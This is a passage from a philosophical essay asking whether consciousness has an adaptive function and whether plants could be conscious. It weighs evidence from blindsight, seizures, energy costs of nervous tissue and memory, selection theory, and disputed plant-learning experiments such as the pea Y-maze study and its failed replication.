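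The comparison between Helen and frogs is no stronger. Humphrey reasons that Helen saw with her midbrain and felt nothing, so a frog, which also sees with its midbrain, feels nothing either. But Helen's midbrain was part of a brain that normally relies on its cortex, while the frog's is its main visual centre. Merker, who places the origin of consciousness in the midbrain, would expect the two to differ. Humphrey also assumes from the start that something as surprising as phenomenal consciousness can hardly be a by-product, so his account can't be evidence against the by-product view.

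### Acting and learning without awareness

Complex partial seizures, which begin in one part of the brain and impair awareness, provide a second kind of evidence. Some patients carry on with what they were doing. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described one who kept driving and later found that he had gone through red lights, and another who kept playing the piano. Philosophers have used such cases to argue that consciousness has a function, because these patients manage only routines. According to Robinson and colleagues, the patients seem unable to make important decisions or form new plans. Fitch and colleagues say more generally that disturbances of consciousness clearly harm behaviour, and take this as initial evidence that consciousness does something.

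The problem is that a seizure disrupts a lot of brain tissue, so it may remove consciousness and separately remove the ability to combine information and make plans. Robinson and colleagues point this out, and the cases can't rule it out because they are descriptions of patients, not experiments that change one thing at a time. The patient who goes through a red light has lost access to the information, but whether the patient has also lost any experience of it is uncertain, as it is in absence epilepsy. F.'s letter raises the same difficulty. He could write, sign and correct it, but Huxley could not tell whether he felt anything at the time.

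Experiments on learning are better controlled. In 2008 Pessiglione and colleagues showed volunteers abstract symbols for a few hundredths of a second, with patterned images before and after so that the volunteers wouldn't consciously see them. The volunteers then chose whether to press a button, which won money after one symbol and lost it after another. They gradually pressed more often for the winning symbol, which suggests that people can learn the results of their actions from cues they don't consciously see.

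Skora and colleagues repeated this in 2023. When they copied the original method, people again seemed to learn, but a separate check could not confirm that all of them had been unaware of the symbols. In a second experiment, they set the display to each person's own threshold and asked after every trial whether the person had seen anything. They could then discard the trials in which a symbol had reached awareness. The learning disappeared, and their statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that people had not learned, rather than leaving the question open.

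This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence that consciousness matters, because the volunteers were healthy and the second experiment checked their awareness on every trial. But a symbol below the threshold produces a weaker signal in the brain and is unavailable for reasoning and decisions, and either could explain the failure to learn without any role for feeling. The experiment also tested awareness of the cue, not of the reward. The volunteers could see whether they had won, so the results don't show whether winning has to feel good for people to learn from it, which is the most important question for the accounts based on pleasure and pain.

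Blindsight, seizures and masked cues share a weakness, because each removes information, or the ability to use it, along with experience. TN may come closest to an exception, since he can use and talk about what he sees while denying that he has visual sensations. But his case rests on his own report that those sensations are absent.

### Where a by-product would turn up

If consciousness is a by-product, it can occur in organisms that gain nothing from it, so showing that it would not benefit plants does not show that they lack it. This doesn't make it more likely that plants are conscious, because where a by-product occurs depends on what produces it.

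Robinson and colleagues suggest that consciousness may come with complex brains, perhaps because a law of nature ties it to large numbers of tightly connected neurons. In that case plants lack consciousness, and corals and *Hydra* probably do too. The argument from adaptive benefit would then have a true conclusion but the wrong reason for it, since these organisms would lack consciousness because of how they are built, not because they stay in one place. Movement would matter only indirectly, if animals needed complex brains to move about well.

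Robinson and colleagues also mention the possibility that any sufficiently powerful information processing gives rise to consciousness. If so, consciousness wouldn't require neurons. Plants might be conscious, depending on how much processing is enough, and so might powerful computers. They can't easily accept this view and also use machines as examples of mental work without consciousness, because on this view the most capable machines would be the most likely to be conscious.

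A broader view is that consciousness comes with life itself, so plants and bacteria have it. Mikhalevich points out that consciousness could still have a function on such a view if it helps to organise living things. But if it doesn't, every organism would feel something without benefiting from it, and step 5 would be false for every plant.

Consciousness may instead have spread by chance, which would make it very hard to predict which organisms have it. Robinson and colleagues accept that it could then vary within a species, as eye colour does, and that some people might lack it. Closely related species would be more likely to share it, but neither movement nor a complex brain would reliably indicate it. We could infer little about plants from common ancestry, because the last ancestor they share with animals was a single cell, and consciousness may have appeared before or after the two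 lineages separated.

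## What consciousness costs

Even if consciousness would be useless to plants, the argument still depends on its claims about cost (step 3) and about what selection does to costly traits (step 4).

Taiz and colleagues argue in *Trends in Plant Science* that plants, which they call "paragons of energy efficiency", don't need mental faculties that use a lot of energy. They link the evolution of neurons, about 500 million years ago, to animals beginning to hunt one another. Sense organs and nerve cells gathered at the front of the body, which helped animals forage, escape and reproduce. Plants compete by spreading out to catch sunlight. They use little energy to grow, because a plant cell enlarges mainly by taking water into an internal compartment, the vacuole, instead of making large amounts of protein. Insects carry the pollen of many flowering plants, so these plants can reproduce without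 travelling.

This is a reasonable explanation of why plants have nothing like a brain. But Taiz and colleagues give no figure for the cost of consciousness, so we have to ask where the cost comes from. Biologists have measured the costs of nerve tissue, senses and learning.

### Brains and eyes

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about a fifth of its resting energy use. Signalling uses much of this energy. *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees* (Watrobska, Codd and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that electrical impulses use almost half of the energy consumed by mammals' grey matter, the part of the brain with the most nerve cell bodies.

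Nerve cells also use energy when they have nothing to signal. According to *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, a blowfly in the dark uses about 2% of its resting energy to keep its light-sensitive cells ready to respond, about a fifth of what those cells use in full daylight.

The Mexican tetra is a small fish with a sighted form in rivers and an eyeless form in caves. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured how much oxygen the sighted fish's eyes and the visual parts of its brain consumed, to calculate how much energy the cave form saves. Vision took 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain make up a smaller share of its body.

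This looks like an example of step 4, since a costly sense became useless and disappeared. Energy does seem to matter to these fish. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), the same researchers found that cavefish had also lost the daily rise and fall in their metabolism. This saved them 27% in energy compared with river fish when each swam in its natural light conditions. But biologists still disagree about why the eyes disappeared. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that Breder, who watched these fish in their caves over many years, doubted that they were short of food, though conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived.

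Some cave-dwelling electric fish in South America make the energy explanation harder to generalise. They have also lost their eyes, but they sense their surroundings by generating electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. On average, they produce stronger fields than their relatives at the surface. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* concludes that the cave fish have enough food, and that they probably lost their eyes because mutations that damaged the eyes were no longer harmful.

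The tetra may instead have lost its eyes through selection for a different trait. Cavefish swim towards vibrations in the water, which helps them find food in the dark, and they have many vibration receptors where the eye would be. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* links the spread of this behaviour to the loss of the eyes. So an organ can disappear because it is costly, because nothing preserves it, or because it gets in the way of another organ. We therefore can't assume that a useless trait disappeared because of its cost.

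### Learning and memory

Learning uses energy and also reduces the number of offspring. For *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2004), Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki used five lines of fruit flies that they had bred for 57 generations to learn well. The flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For three hours each day, the experimenters added bitter quinine to one of the jellies, switching between them daily, so the flies had to learn again which one to avoid every day for 24 days. Other flies from the same lines lived in the same conditions without quinine.

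From about the twelfth day, the flies that had to keep learning laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with their relatives. Quinine had no such effect in five ordinary lines, which hardly learned at all, so the decline came from learning and not from the unpleasant taste. Mery and Kawecki suggest that the flies may have spent energy on collecting and storing information, and that old memories may have interfered with new ones, making the flies worse at deciding where to lay.

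Mery and Kawecki's next experiment gave clearer evidence that memory uses energy. Fruit flies have two kinds of lasting memory, and only one, long-term memory, requires the fly to make new proteins. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* (2005), they trained flies to form one kind or the other and then exposed them to extreme stress, such as drying out. Flies that had formed long-term memories coped less well, while the other kind of memory had no detectable effect. Alzforum reports that the flies with long-term memories died four hours earlier on average, a 19% reduction in survival time.

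Plaçais and Preat, in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, found that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events, which seems to save energy. When the researchers activated the neurons that normally support these memories, the starving flies formed them again but died sooner. National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die* reports that they lost about a third of their remaining lives. Hungry flies can still form long-term memories of finding food, which makes sense because the food provides the energy the memory requires.

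The cost isn't always so clear. Watrobska and colleagues trained honeybees to associate a smell with sugar. Over the next 20 hours, these bees drank more sugar solution than bees given the same rewards without the smell. In a second experiment, they measured how much carbon dioxide bees gave off at four times between 1 and 72 hours after training, and found no difference. They tested the bees in groups of five, so they could have missed a small effect in each bee.

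*What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning. They lived as long as other wasps, stored as much fat and laid as many eggs. But when the experimenters stopped selecting for fast learning, the ability declined towards its original level, which suggests it had a small cost that these measurements did not detect. This supports step 4, because it shows that selection can remove an ability whose cost is too small to measure directly.

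A trait's benefits can also outweigh its drawbacks in some environments. *The quick are the dead* reports that guppies bred for large brains tended to have fewer offspring but survived better among predators. The drawbacks of a mental capacity are therefore little evidence that an animal would be better off without it.

### The sea squirt's two nervous systems

The sea squirt is a favourite example of an animal that gives up its brain when it stops travelling. Its tadpole-like larva swims for a few hours or days, using a small nervous system with a balance organ and, in many species, a simple light sensor. It then attaches itself permanently to a rock and, in the popular story, eats its own brain. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás has used the sea squirt to argue that brains evolved to control movement.

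As the animal changes into an adult, it breaks down its tail and most of its larval nervous system, but the story leaves out that it also builds a new ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells. Nerves from this ganglion run to the muscles that close the adult's two openings and squeeze its body when something disturbs it.

As it becomes an adult, the sea squirt loses the nerve tissue it used for steering as a larva, which fits the idea that idle nerve tissue isn't worth keeping. But it remakes most of its body at the same time, so it may not lose the larval brain because of the energy needed to maintain it. The adult also has nerve cells although it never moves from place to place, as do corals and barnacles. Nobody knows whether the larva or the adult feels anything, so we can't compare them to estimate the resources that feeling requires.

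### Whether feeling has a price of its own

These measurements concern nerve tissue, a sense or a memory, and none isolates the cost of having an experience. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich accepts that consciousness might be costly, because it uses energy or displaces some other useful function, but she writes that such claims "require independent evidence that we do not yet have". The complexity or cost that some theories attribute to consciousness may belong to brain processes that merely accompany it.

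Some of these energy demands clearly arise where most researchers doubt there is any feeling. Watrobska and colleagues cite a study of mutant nematodes that take in too little food to form long-term memories. Klein and Barron place nematodes below the lower limit of consciousness. If they are right, memory takes a lot of energy even in an animal that feels nothing. Severed spinal cords presumably use energy when they learn, too.

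To measure how much energy experience itself uses, researchers would need to compare two brains that did exactly the same processing, only one of which was conscious. General anaesthesia doesn't provide this comparison, because it also reduces the activity of nerve cells throughout the brain. It can cut the brain's energy use by around half, but that saving reflects the drop in activity, and we can't tell how much of it, if any, comes from the loss of experience.

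Mallatt and colleagues use energy costs differently. They assume that if a brain or body spends energy on detailed maps of its surroundings, it will use the maps, perhaps as mental images to guide its movements. Assuming that the maps are used is a sensible application of step 4, because selection would be unlikely to preserve maps that took a lot of energy and did nothing. But an animal could use a map without experiencing it, as the walking robot reaCog presumably does. The energy spent on a map is evidence that the map is useful, and we need another reason to think the animal experiences it.

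### How small a cost selection can remove

Suppose, all the same, that consciousness has a cost of its own and brings a plant no benefit. Step 4 then requires a mutation that removes it to spread until every plant in the population carries it, which geneticists call fixation. Most plants and animals have two copies of each gene, so the mutation starts as one copy among 2*N* in a breeding population of effective size *N*. Let *s* be the advantage of carrying one copy, and 2*s* the advantage of carrying two. The chance of fixation is then approximately:

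(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

The formula is undefined when *s* is zero, but as *s* approaches zero the result approaches 1/(2*N*), the chance for a mutation that makes no difference. The table uses a population of 10,000. Its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows *s* for the loss of consciousness in any organism.

| Advantage of one copy (*s*) | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
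|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 0.00005 | the same |
| 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 1.02 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.000061 | 1.2 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 4 times |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 40 times |

At *s* = 0.001, the mutation is forty times as likely to spread as a neutral one, but at *s* = 0.000001 it is barely more likely. The transition occurs around 1/(4*N*), which here is 0.000025, so selection reliably removes an idle trait only if *s* is well above that. This is the same threshold as the 1/(2*N*) given earlier, which applied to the trait's total reduction in fitness. That total is 2*s*, because a plant needs two copies of the mutation to avoid all of it.

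Even a mutation with an advantage of 0.001 disappears 998 times out of 1,000, usually because its first few carriers happen not to pass it on. Selection can still remove the trait because such mutations recur. If one gene copy in a million mutates this way in each generation, a new mutation appears about every 50 generations among the population's 20,000 copies. One in 500 of these spreads, so the trait would last about 25,000 generations on average.

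Even if consciousness did not reduce fitness, losing it would take about a million generations. Land plants have existed for more than 400 million years, so if the ancestors of plants were conscious because of genes that did nothing else, plants would probably have lost consciousness by now. This supports the "keep" half of step 4 without relying on step 3. But the reasoning fails if the same genes also do something useful, because mutations that disable them would then harm the plant and would not spread.

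Even a small cost can exceed the threshold. As a rough assumption, suppose that wasting a certain share of its energy reduces a plant's offspring by the same share. In a population of 10,000, the threshold would then be one part in 20,000 of the plant's energy. Any noticeable cost would exceed that in a small plant, but perhaps not in a large one.

A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram. If it uses as much energy per gram as a human brain, it runs on about 15 millionths of a watt. A small weed that produces half a gram of dry matter in two months stores energy at an average rate of about 2 thousandths of a watt, so an organ that used as much energy as the bee's brain would take nearly 1% of that. A large tree that adds 50 kilograms of dry matter a year stores energy at about 30 watts, and the same organ would take one two-millionth of that. If the organ did nothing useful, selection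 would remove it from the weed but would have almost no effect on it in the tree. Nobody knows what a plant would need in order to feel. But if the energy required doesn't grow with the size of the organism, we can't say it would be too much for plants in general.

### The difficulty for step 3

The possible answers about cost are awkward for the argument's defender. If consciousness costs nothing beyond the processing that produces it, step 3 is false of consciousness itself, and natural selection can remove the experience only by removing the processing.

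The defender can answer that the processing itself takes a lot of energy and that plants have no use for it. This is probably what Taiz and colleagues have in mind. But then we need to know what kind of processing produces consciousness, and people who think plants are conscious disagree with Taiz and colleagues about that. If we did know, we could examine plants to see whether they do it, and would have little need to argue from whether they have the energy for it.

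If consciousness has an extra cost, step 3 is true. But then animals have borne that cost for a very long time, perhaps more than 500 million years on Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, which suggests that consciousness benefits them. Mikhalevich agrees that a trait that is complex and costly to develop and maintain is likely to have a function. This inference fails if selection can't remove the cost without losing something more valuable, as with the imaginary animals whose horns could only be white.

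This would support the view that consciousness is an adaptation in animals, but it wouldn't show what the benefit is or whether plants could share it. Plants do spend a lot of resources on things that benefit them. Many flowers, for example, use sugar to make nectar, which attracts the insects that carry their pollen. The resources needed for consciousness would count against it in plants only if they got too little in return, so the case for step 3 depends on whether step 2 is right that consciousness is a net benefit only to organisms that move about.

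## Functions that need no locomotion, and the case of plants

Critics of step 2 have looked for benefits of consciousness that do not depend on locomotion, both in the feelings that help keep the body's internal state within safe limits and in the slow choices that plants make as they grow.

### Thirst, fatigue and the body's internal state

Thirst, hunger, tiredness and the need for air concern the body rather than the world around it. Antonio Damasio calls them homeostatic feelings, because they reflect how well the body is staying within the limits needed for survival. The physiologist Derek Denton called the most urgent of them "primordial emotions" and suggested that consciousness began with them. In 2025 Damasio and the neuroscientist Wolf Singer linked the adaptive role of consciousness to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. If consciousness did begin this way,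 it first served to regulate the body and only later to guide it through space.

When a person loses water, the blood becomes saltier. Cells in the brain detect a rise of 1 or 2% and trigger the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. The person feels none of this. But the kidneys can only save water. They have to remove about 600 milliosmoles (a measure of dissolved particles) of waste a day, and a litre of urine can hold at most about 1,200, so they use at least half a litre of water a day. The body loses more through the breath and skin. Only drinking can replace the loss, and the person gets thirstier as the blood gets saltier.

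People therefore seem to feel the problems that they can solve by behaving differently. The body also keeps blood calcium within narrow limits, but it does this by adjusting the bones, gut and kidneys, and people don't feel a slight shortage. Thirst fades within minutes of drinking, before most of the water has reached the blood, so it is better understood as a signal to start and stop drinking than as a simple reflection of the blood's state. Similarly, in Merker's example, the panic of suffocation comes when a person may need to act.

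Even fatigue, which reduces activity, saves energy only for an animal that would otherwise have been active. A fever raises the body's energy use by roughly a tenth for each degree, and a sick animal that lies down can use the energy it saves to sustain the fever.

A feeling could be useful without affecting behaviour if it helped the body directly. For example, it might set priorities among the organs by diverting energy from digestion to fighting an infection. However, the body does most of this work without feeling. The immune system recognises a virus, selects a response and can retain a memory of the virus for decades, while the person notices only the aches and the fever. The human evidence therefore suggests that homeostatic feelings help mainly by changing what we do.

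This does not rescue step 2, because an animal can change what it does without travelling. Like the tube worm that hides from a shadow, a mussel fixed to a rock faces a trade-off. At low tide, closing its shell keeps water in but cuts off most of its oxygen. If mussels feel anything, something like thirst and air hunger could help them decide when to open.

### Dreams and paralysis

People can be conscious while hardly moving at all. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the brainstem blocks the signals to most of the muscles, so people can dream of running while lying still. Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke that damages the pathways from the brain to the muscles. Many patients are fully awake but can only blink or move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eye while an assistant recited the alphabet.

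Dreamers and locked-in patients, like the surgical patients who were awake but paralysed, show that consciousness can occur without movement, but not that it could have evolved without movement. They inherited their brains from ancestors that moved about, and most of them learned to use those brains while moving about themselves.

Dreaming would count against step 2 if it helped animals in some way that had nothing to do with their waking behaviour. Researchers usually propose that dreaming helps animals rehearse escapes from danger or strengthen memories, and both would help an animal only after it woke up. If dreams are by-products of sleep, as Flanagan argued, they have no benefit to explain.

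These cases are more of a problem for theories that say experience depends on action at the time. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo discuss one such theory, the sensorimotor theory, as a possible framework for studying plants. According to this theory, experience comes from how sensations change with actions, so a sponge feels soft because of the way it gives when someone presses it. But a dreamer can feel a soft sponge without pressing anything. Supporters can answer that the dreamer is using knowledge gained from pressing things earlier, but then the experience itself does not need the movement.

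### Growth as behaviour

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that locomotion is only one kind of movement and a poor guide to which organisms have minds. Plants move by growing faster on one side than the other and by changing the water pressure in their cells. The plant physiologist Anthony Trewavas has long argued that plants change their form to achieve much of what animals achieve by changing position. Growth is slow and often irreversible, so a plant that grows the wrong way may be at a disadvantage for the rest of its life. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo conclude that plants need to anticipate conditions as well as respond to them.

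They give many examples that look like choices:

- Dodder, a parasitic vine that cannot feed itself by photosynthesis, grows towards the scent of both tomato and wheat, but prefers the more nutritious tomato when it can reach either.
- Roots of thale cress, a small weed, bend upwards, against their usual direction of growth, before they reach a layer of very salty jelly.
- The same weed makes toxins in response to the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, but not to those of wind or insect song.
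- Creeping cinquefoil changes the angle and area of its leaves to suit the height and density of its competitors.

Sugar that a plant uses to make toxins is not available for growing leaves, so these choices also involve trade-offs. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that if sentience makes it easier to pursue goals and make decisions, it could be useful to any organism that does these things, and they think plants do. They say that they are not offering a positive argument for plant consciousness and that attributing sentience to plants may be premature, but they object that critics rule it out before investigating.

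Mallatt and colleagues think this kind of argument depends on ambiguous words. Trewavas and others have described consciousness as the capacity to be aware of the environment and integrate sensory information for purposeful behaviour. Mallatt and colleagues accept this description only if "aware" means having a felt experience and "purposeful" means intended. Otherwise it fits any organism that has evolved to respond well to its surroundings, including bacteria.

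They also argue that ordinary chemistry explains what plants do. When light falls on one side of a stem, the hormone auxin builds up on the shaded side, the cells there lengthen, and the stem bends towards the light. In dry soil, another hormone, abscisic acid, makes the cells around each leaf pore lose salts and water, which closes the pore and reduces evaporation. When an insect wounds a leaf of thale cress, glutamate from the wound sets off a wave of calcium that spreads to other leaves and starts their defences. Rosciglione notes that there is little dispute about the calcium wave itself, but there is disagreement about whether to call it cognition or sophisticated physiology that involves no mind.

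A chemical explanation does not by itself rule out feeling, just as a full account of the fleeing antelope's nerve cells would not rule out its terror. But we know from our own case that some brain activity is felt, and we have no comparable example in which the movement of a hormone through a stem is felt. Dołęga, Siekierski and Cleeremans similarly argue, in a 2023 reply to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, that supporters of plant sentience need to find mechanisms in plants that work like those behind sentient behaviour in animals, as well as behaviour that looks similar.

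### Peas and risk

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) tested whether pea plants respond to risk when choosing where to grow roots. They divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient supply, which was constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low.

Biologists who study foraging animals would predict this pattern. Suppose a forager needs 10 units of food to survive and must choose between two sources that each supply 8 units on average. The constant source always supplies 8, so a forager that chooses it will starve. The variable source supplies either 4 or 12, so a forager that chooses it survives half the time. If both sources average 12 instead, the constant one is safe, while a forager using one that supplies 8 or 16 starves half the time. A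 forager should therefore take risks when it is short of food and avoid them when it has plenty.

The peas match this rule, but they may not be following it. Suppose that a root grows according to the nutrients around it at the time, and that its growth speeds up at first and then levels off as nutrients increase. The numbers here are invented:

| Average supply | Growth in the constant pot | Growth in the variable pot |
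|---|---|---|
| Low (2 units) | 4 cm at a steady 2 units | 5 cm on average (1 cm at 1 unit, 9 cm at 3 units) |
| High (11 units) | 32 cm at a steady 11 units | 31.5 cm on average (30 cm at 10 units, 33 cm at 12 units) |

A root like this would seem to gamble when nutrients were scarce and play safe when they were plentiful, without comparing the pots or registering risk. Dener and colleagues acknowledge that uneven effects of nitrogen in the root and the whole plant may explain part of their result, through mechanisms that did not evolve to deal with risk. They add that some animals' sensitivity to risk has a similar explanation. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'*, the team says it wanted to test how well ideas about optimal choice in animals with brains predict "the solutions evolved by plants".

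The experiment is therefore good evidence that plants can distribute their roots well in an uncertain environment. It also shows that an organism that stays in one place faces problems like those that consciousness might help to solve, but it provides very little evidence about whether the pea solves them by feeling anything.

### Can a pea learn what a breeze means?

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) reported the learning experiment that Taiz and colleagues doubted in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They grew each pea seedling in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. The plants had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session, a small fan blew down one arm of the pipe for 90 minutes. A blue light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. For some plants the light was always on the same arm as the fan, and for others it was always on the opposite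 arm. The light moved between the arms from session to session, so only the fan indicated where it would appear.

On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The experimenters placed the fan so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one last lit. Another 19 seedlings got neither fan nor light, and all of them grew into the arm that was last lit. Of the 26 tested with the fan, 17 (65%) grew into the arm where it predicted light. Eight of the 13 trained with light on the fan's side grew toward the fan, and nine of the 13 trained with light on the opposite side grew away from it.

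If each of the 26 plants had chosen an arm at random, 17 or more would have made the predicted choice about 8% of the time. The evidence for learning therefore depends mostly on the comparison with the 19 plants that all followed the last light. If the breeze merely disrupted this tendency, about half the plants would grow each way, which is hard to distinguish from 17 out of 26. In a second experiment, most peas trained during their day again grew towards the fan. Peas trained at other phases of their daily cycle did not, which Gagliano and colleagues interpret as a sign that the plants learn during the hours when light is normally available.

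Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the first experiment with more plants. The plants were scored by someone who had no other part in the experiment and did not know how each had been trained, whereas in the original study the experimenters did the scoring. Markel also added controls to check whether a fan disrupted the plants' growth towards the last light, and found no significant effect. Tested plants did not differ significantly from controls, whether the fan and light had been on the same arm during training (61 tested, 60 controls, p = 0.335) or on opposite arms (42 tested, 40 controls, p = 0.387).

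Markel's controls also had only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been, whereas every control in the original experiment had done so. Markel used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and had to exclude about 40% of the plants for growing too fast or too slowly.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's experiment could not test learning. The peas could learn to associate the fan with light only if light steered them as reliably as food makes a dog salivate. Gagliano and colleagues suggested that stray light had made the peas' response unreliable, because Markel had put the plants close together in a small cabinet.

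In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Markel replies that the original control results are the surprising ones. Most experiments on growth towards light use at least three hours of light from one side, and thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after one hour. The light in the Y-shaped pipes also came mostly from above, and the peas had already had light from both directions. Markel accepts that the close spacing let in more background light, but argues from a comparison of images that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in brightness.

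Gagliano and colleagues are right that an experiment in which light hardly affects the plants is a poor test of whether they learn about light. But this does little to support the original result, which depends on control plants growing toward the last light every time, and nobody has shown why they should. Markel does not claim to have ruled out learning in plants.

Later work has not settled the question. Calvo's group also tried to repeat the experiment. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that any replication has to solve, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. Opaque pipes also prevent researchers from watching the plants grow, according to the group's project page at the University of Murcia, which describes a plan for a larger replication with time-lapse photography and a method published in advance. A database of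 replications, FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, lists only Markel's attempt, which it records as a failure.

Other studies of plant learning have similar gaps. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo cite an experiment in which wild strawberries learned to associate nutrients with light or shade. Mallatt and colleagues point out that plants trained to find nutrients in the light later grew more mass in lit patches, but not more shoots. Plants trained in the shade showed the reverse pattern, though not quite significantly. The experimenters also used a chemical that should have erased the plants' memory, but its only significant effect was the opposite of what they had predicted.

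A more recent report, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, describes tomatoes that received ultrasound and drought together in a single training period. Five days later, the experimenters applied only one of the two, and the genes that responded suggested the plants had linked them. The association is at the level of genes, and the experimenters say they still need to find out how long it lasts and how strong the signals have to be.

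Even if peas were convincingly shown to learn by association, this would be far from unlimited associative learning, which Ginsburg and Jablonka treat as a marker of consciousness. The peas had to learn only about one breeze and one light, which overlapped in time. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore see no evidence of unlimited associative learning in plants, though its absence doesn't show that plants lack feeling. Mallatt and colleagues go further and argue that simple associative learning would be irrelevant to whether plants are conscious, because a severed spinal cord can do it.

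### Reacting and planning

Mallatt and colleagues think that proactive behaviour is a sign of consciousness. They call an organism reactive if it follows a signal it can currently sense, as a root does when it grows towards richer soil. They call it proactive if it can reach a goal without such a signal, by using memory and a mental map of its surroundings.

Their example is an experiment by Tarsitano and Jackson on hunting spiders. Each spider began on top of a tall cylinder, from which it could see two perches, one holding prey. To reach either perch, it had to climb down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and choose between two paths made of bent poles, which forced it to go back and forth. The prey was sealed in clear plastic, so it left no scent, and the spiders had never encountered the apparatus. They usually chose the right path two to four times as often as the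 wrong one. They must have worked out something about the route before they set off and remembered it on the way.

According to Mallatt and colleagues, no experiment has shown a plant doing this, because experimenters have always left the plant a signal to follow. They compare plants with the nematode *C. elegans*, which finds distant food by following smells, tastes and moisture, and searches in a set pattern when it loses the trail. A climbing plant searches in a similar way, sweeping its tip in circles until it touches a support.

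One objection is that the spider's task suits an animal with eyes and legs. Linson and Calvo (2020), in *Zoocentrism in the weeds*, warn that a model of animal cognition can only find cognition in animals. The warning is fair, but researchers could adapt the task. They could let a climbing plant detect two supports by scent, remove the scent, and see whether the plant grew round an obstacle to the support it had preferred. Success would be good evidence against Mallatt and colleagues.

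A more serious problem is that some plant behaviour fits neither category. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a relative of the hollyhock, turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without sun. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave sensitive plants two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark hours before a day with light than before a day without it. The researchers later changed the length of the days to separate counting from timing, and conclude that the movements depend on the number of periods of light.

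These plants had no light to follow, but a plant can anticipate without a mental map. The Venus flytrap usually closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 to 30 seconds. Each touch raises the level of calcium in the trap, and the level then falls, so the second touch has to come soon enough to push it over a threshold. A daily clock combined with some slower chemical change might similarly produce a three-day pattern, though nobody has shown how the sensitive plant does it.

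The spider experiment is also weaker evidence of feeling than Mallatt and colleagues suggest. It shows that spiders plan a route, but the walking robot reaCog plans too, presumably without feeling anything.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo think their critics see plant behaviour as reactive and hardwired, and they answer with examples of flexible behaviour. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023) later objected in *Plant sentience* that this treats "hardwired" and "sentient" as the only options. They are right that an organism can be flexible without being sentient. The immune system is flexible, and so are cells that find their way through mazes.

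### Veit and Yilmaz on plant minds

Veit's theory seemed to have trouble excluding plants, because it ties consciousness to the difficulty of dividing resources among growth, survival and reproduction. Veit asked Özlem Yilmaz, who has doctorates in plant biology and philosophy, to assess the theory as it applies to plants. In *Environmental complexity, cognition, and plant stress physiology*, Yilmaz (2024) argues that all organisms are cognitive because they sense their surroundings, adjust their internal processes and act on their environment. Yilmaz suggests stress may be as useful a concept as Veit's pathological complexity for understanding how organisms cope with difficult conditions.

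Yilmaz allows that plants might have some unknown capacity that would count as a plant version of consciousness, and objects to calling them the least conscious organisms, but does not argue that they are conscious. Yilmaz also wants to keep the ethics of plant research separate from animal welfare, which concerns conscious experience, and approvingly quotes a warning that careless comparisons with plants can trivialise animal suffering.

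Veit (2025), in *Comparative consciousness research in ecological context*, replies that plants have cognition but not consciousness, even when they face very complex problems. An animal has to choose one action at a time because its possible actions compete for the same body. Veit thinks plants do not face this problem in the same way. In a plant, each cell makes its own decisions in parallel with the others, influenced by their signals, like people working together in a company. We can usefully describe a company as if it had goals, but we do not think it has a single consciousness. Veit concludes that consciousness would have "no useful role" in a plant.

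This reply changes the basis of step 2. On Veit's account, plants have no use for consciousness because they are decentralised. Locomotion matters because it forces an organism to choose one thing to do at a time, as Merker also argued. This explanation is more plausible than saying that plants lead simple lives. It also explains why leaf growth is not the relevant kind of movement, since a tree can grow towards light on one side while it drops leaves on the other.

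Even so, some of a plant's decisions affect the whole plant. Many annual plants flower once and then die, so flowering too early or too late can ruin their only chance to reproduce. Leaves sense the length of the day and send a protein to the growing tips, which then start to make flowers. Veit can point out that this works without a central decision-maker, just as a company can close a factory without having a mind. But the comparison cannot show that plants lack feeling, because it relies on the intuition that a company is not conscious. It gives more reason to doubt that a plant would have one unified experience than to doubt that parts of it might feel something.

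### From possible benefit to actual feeling

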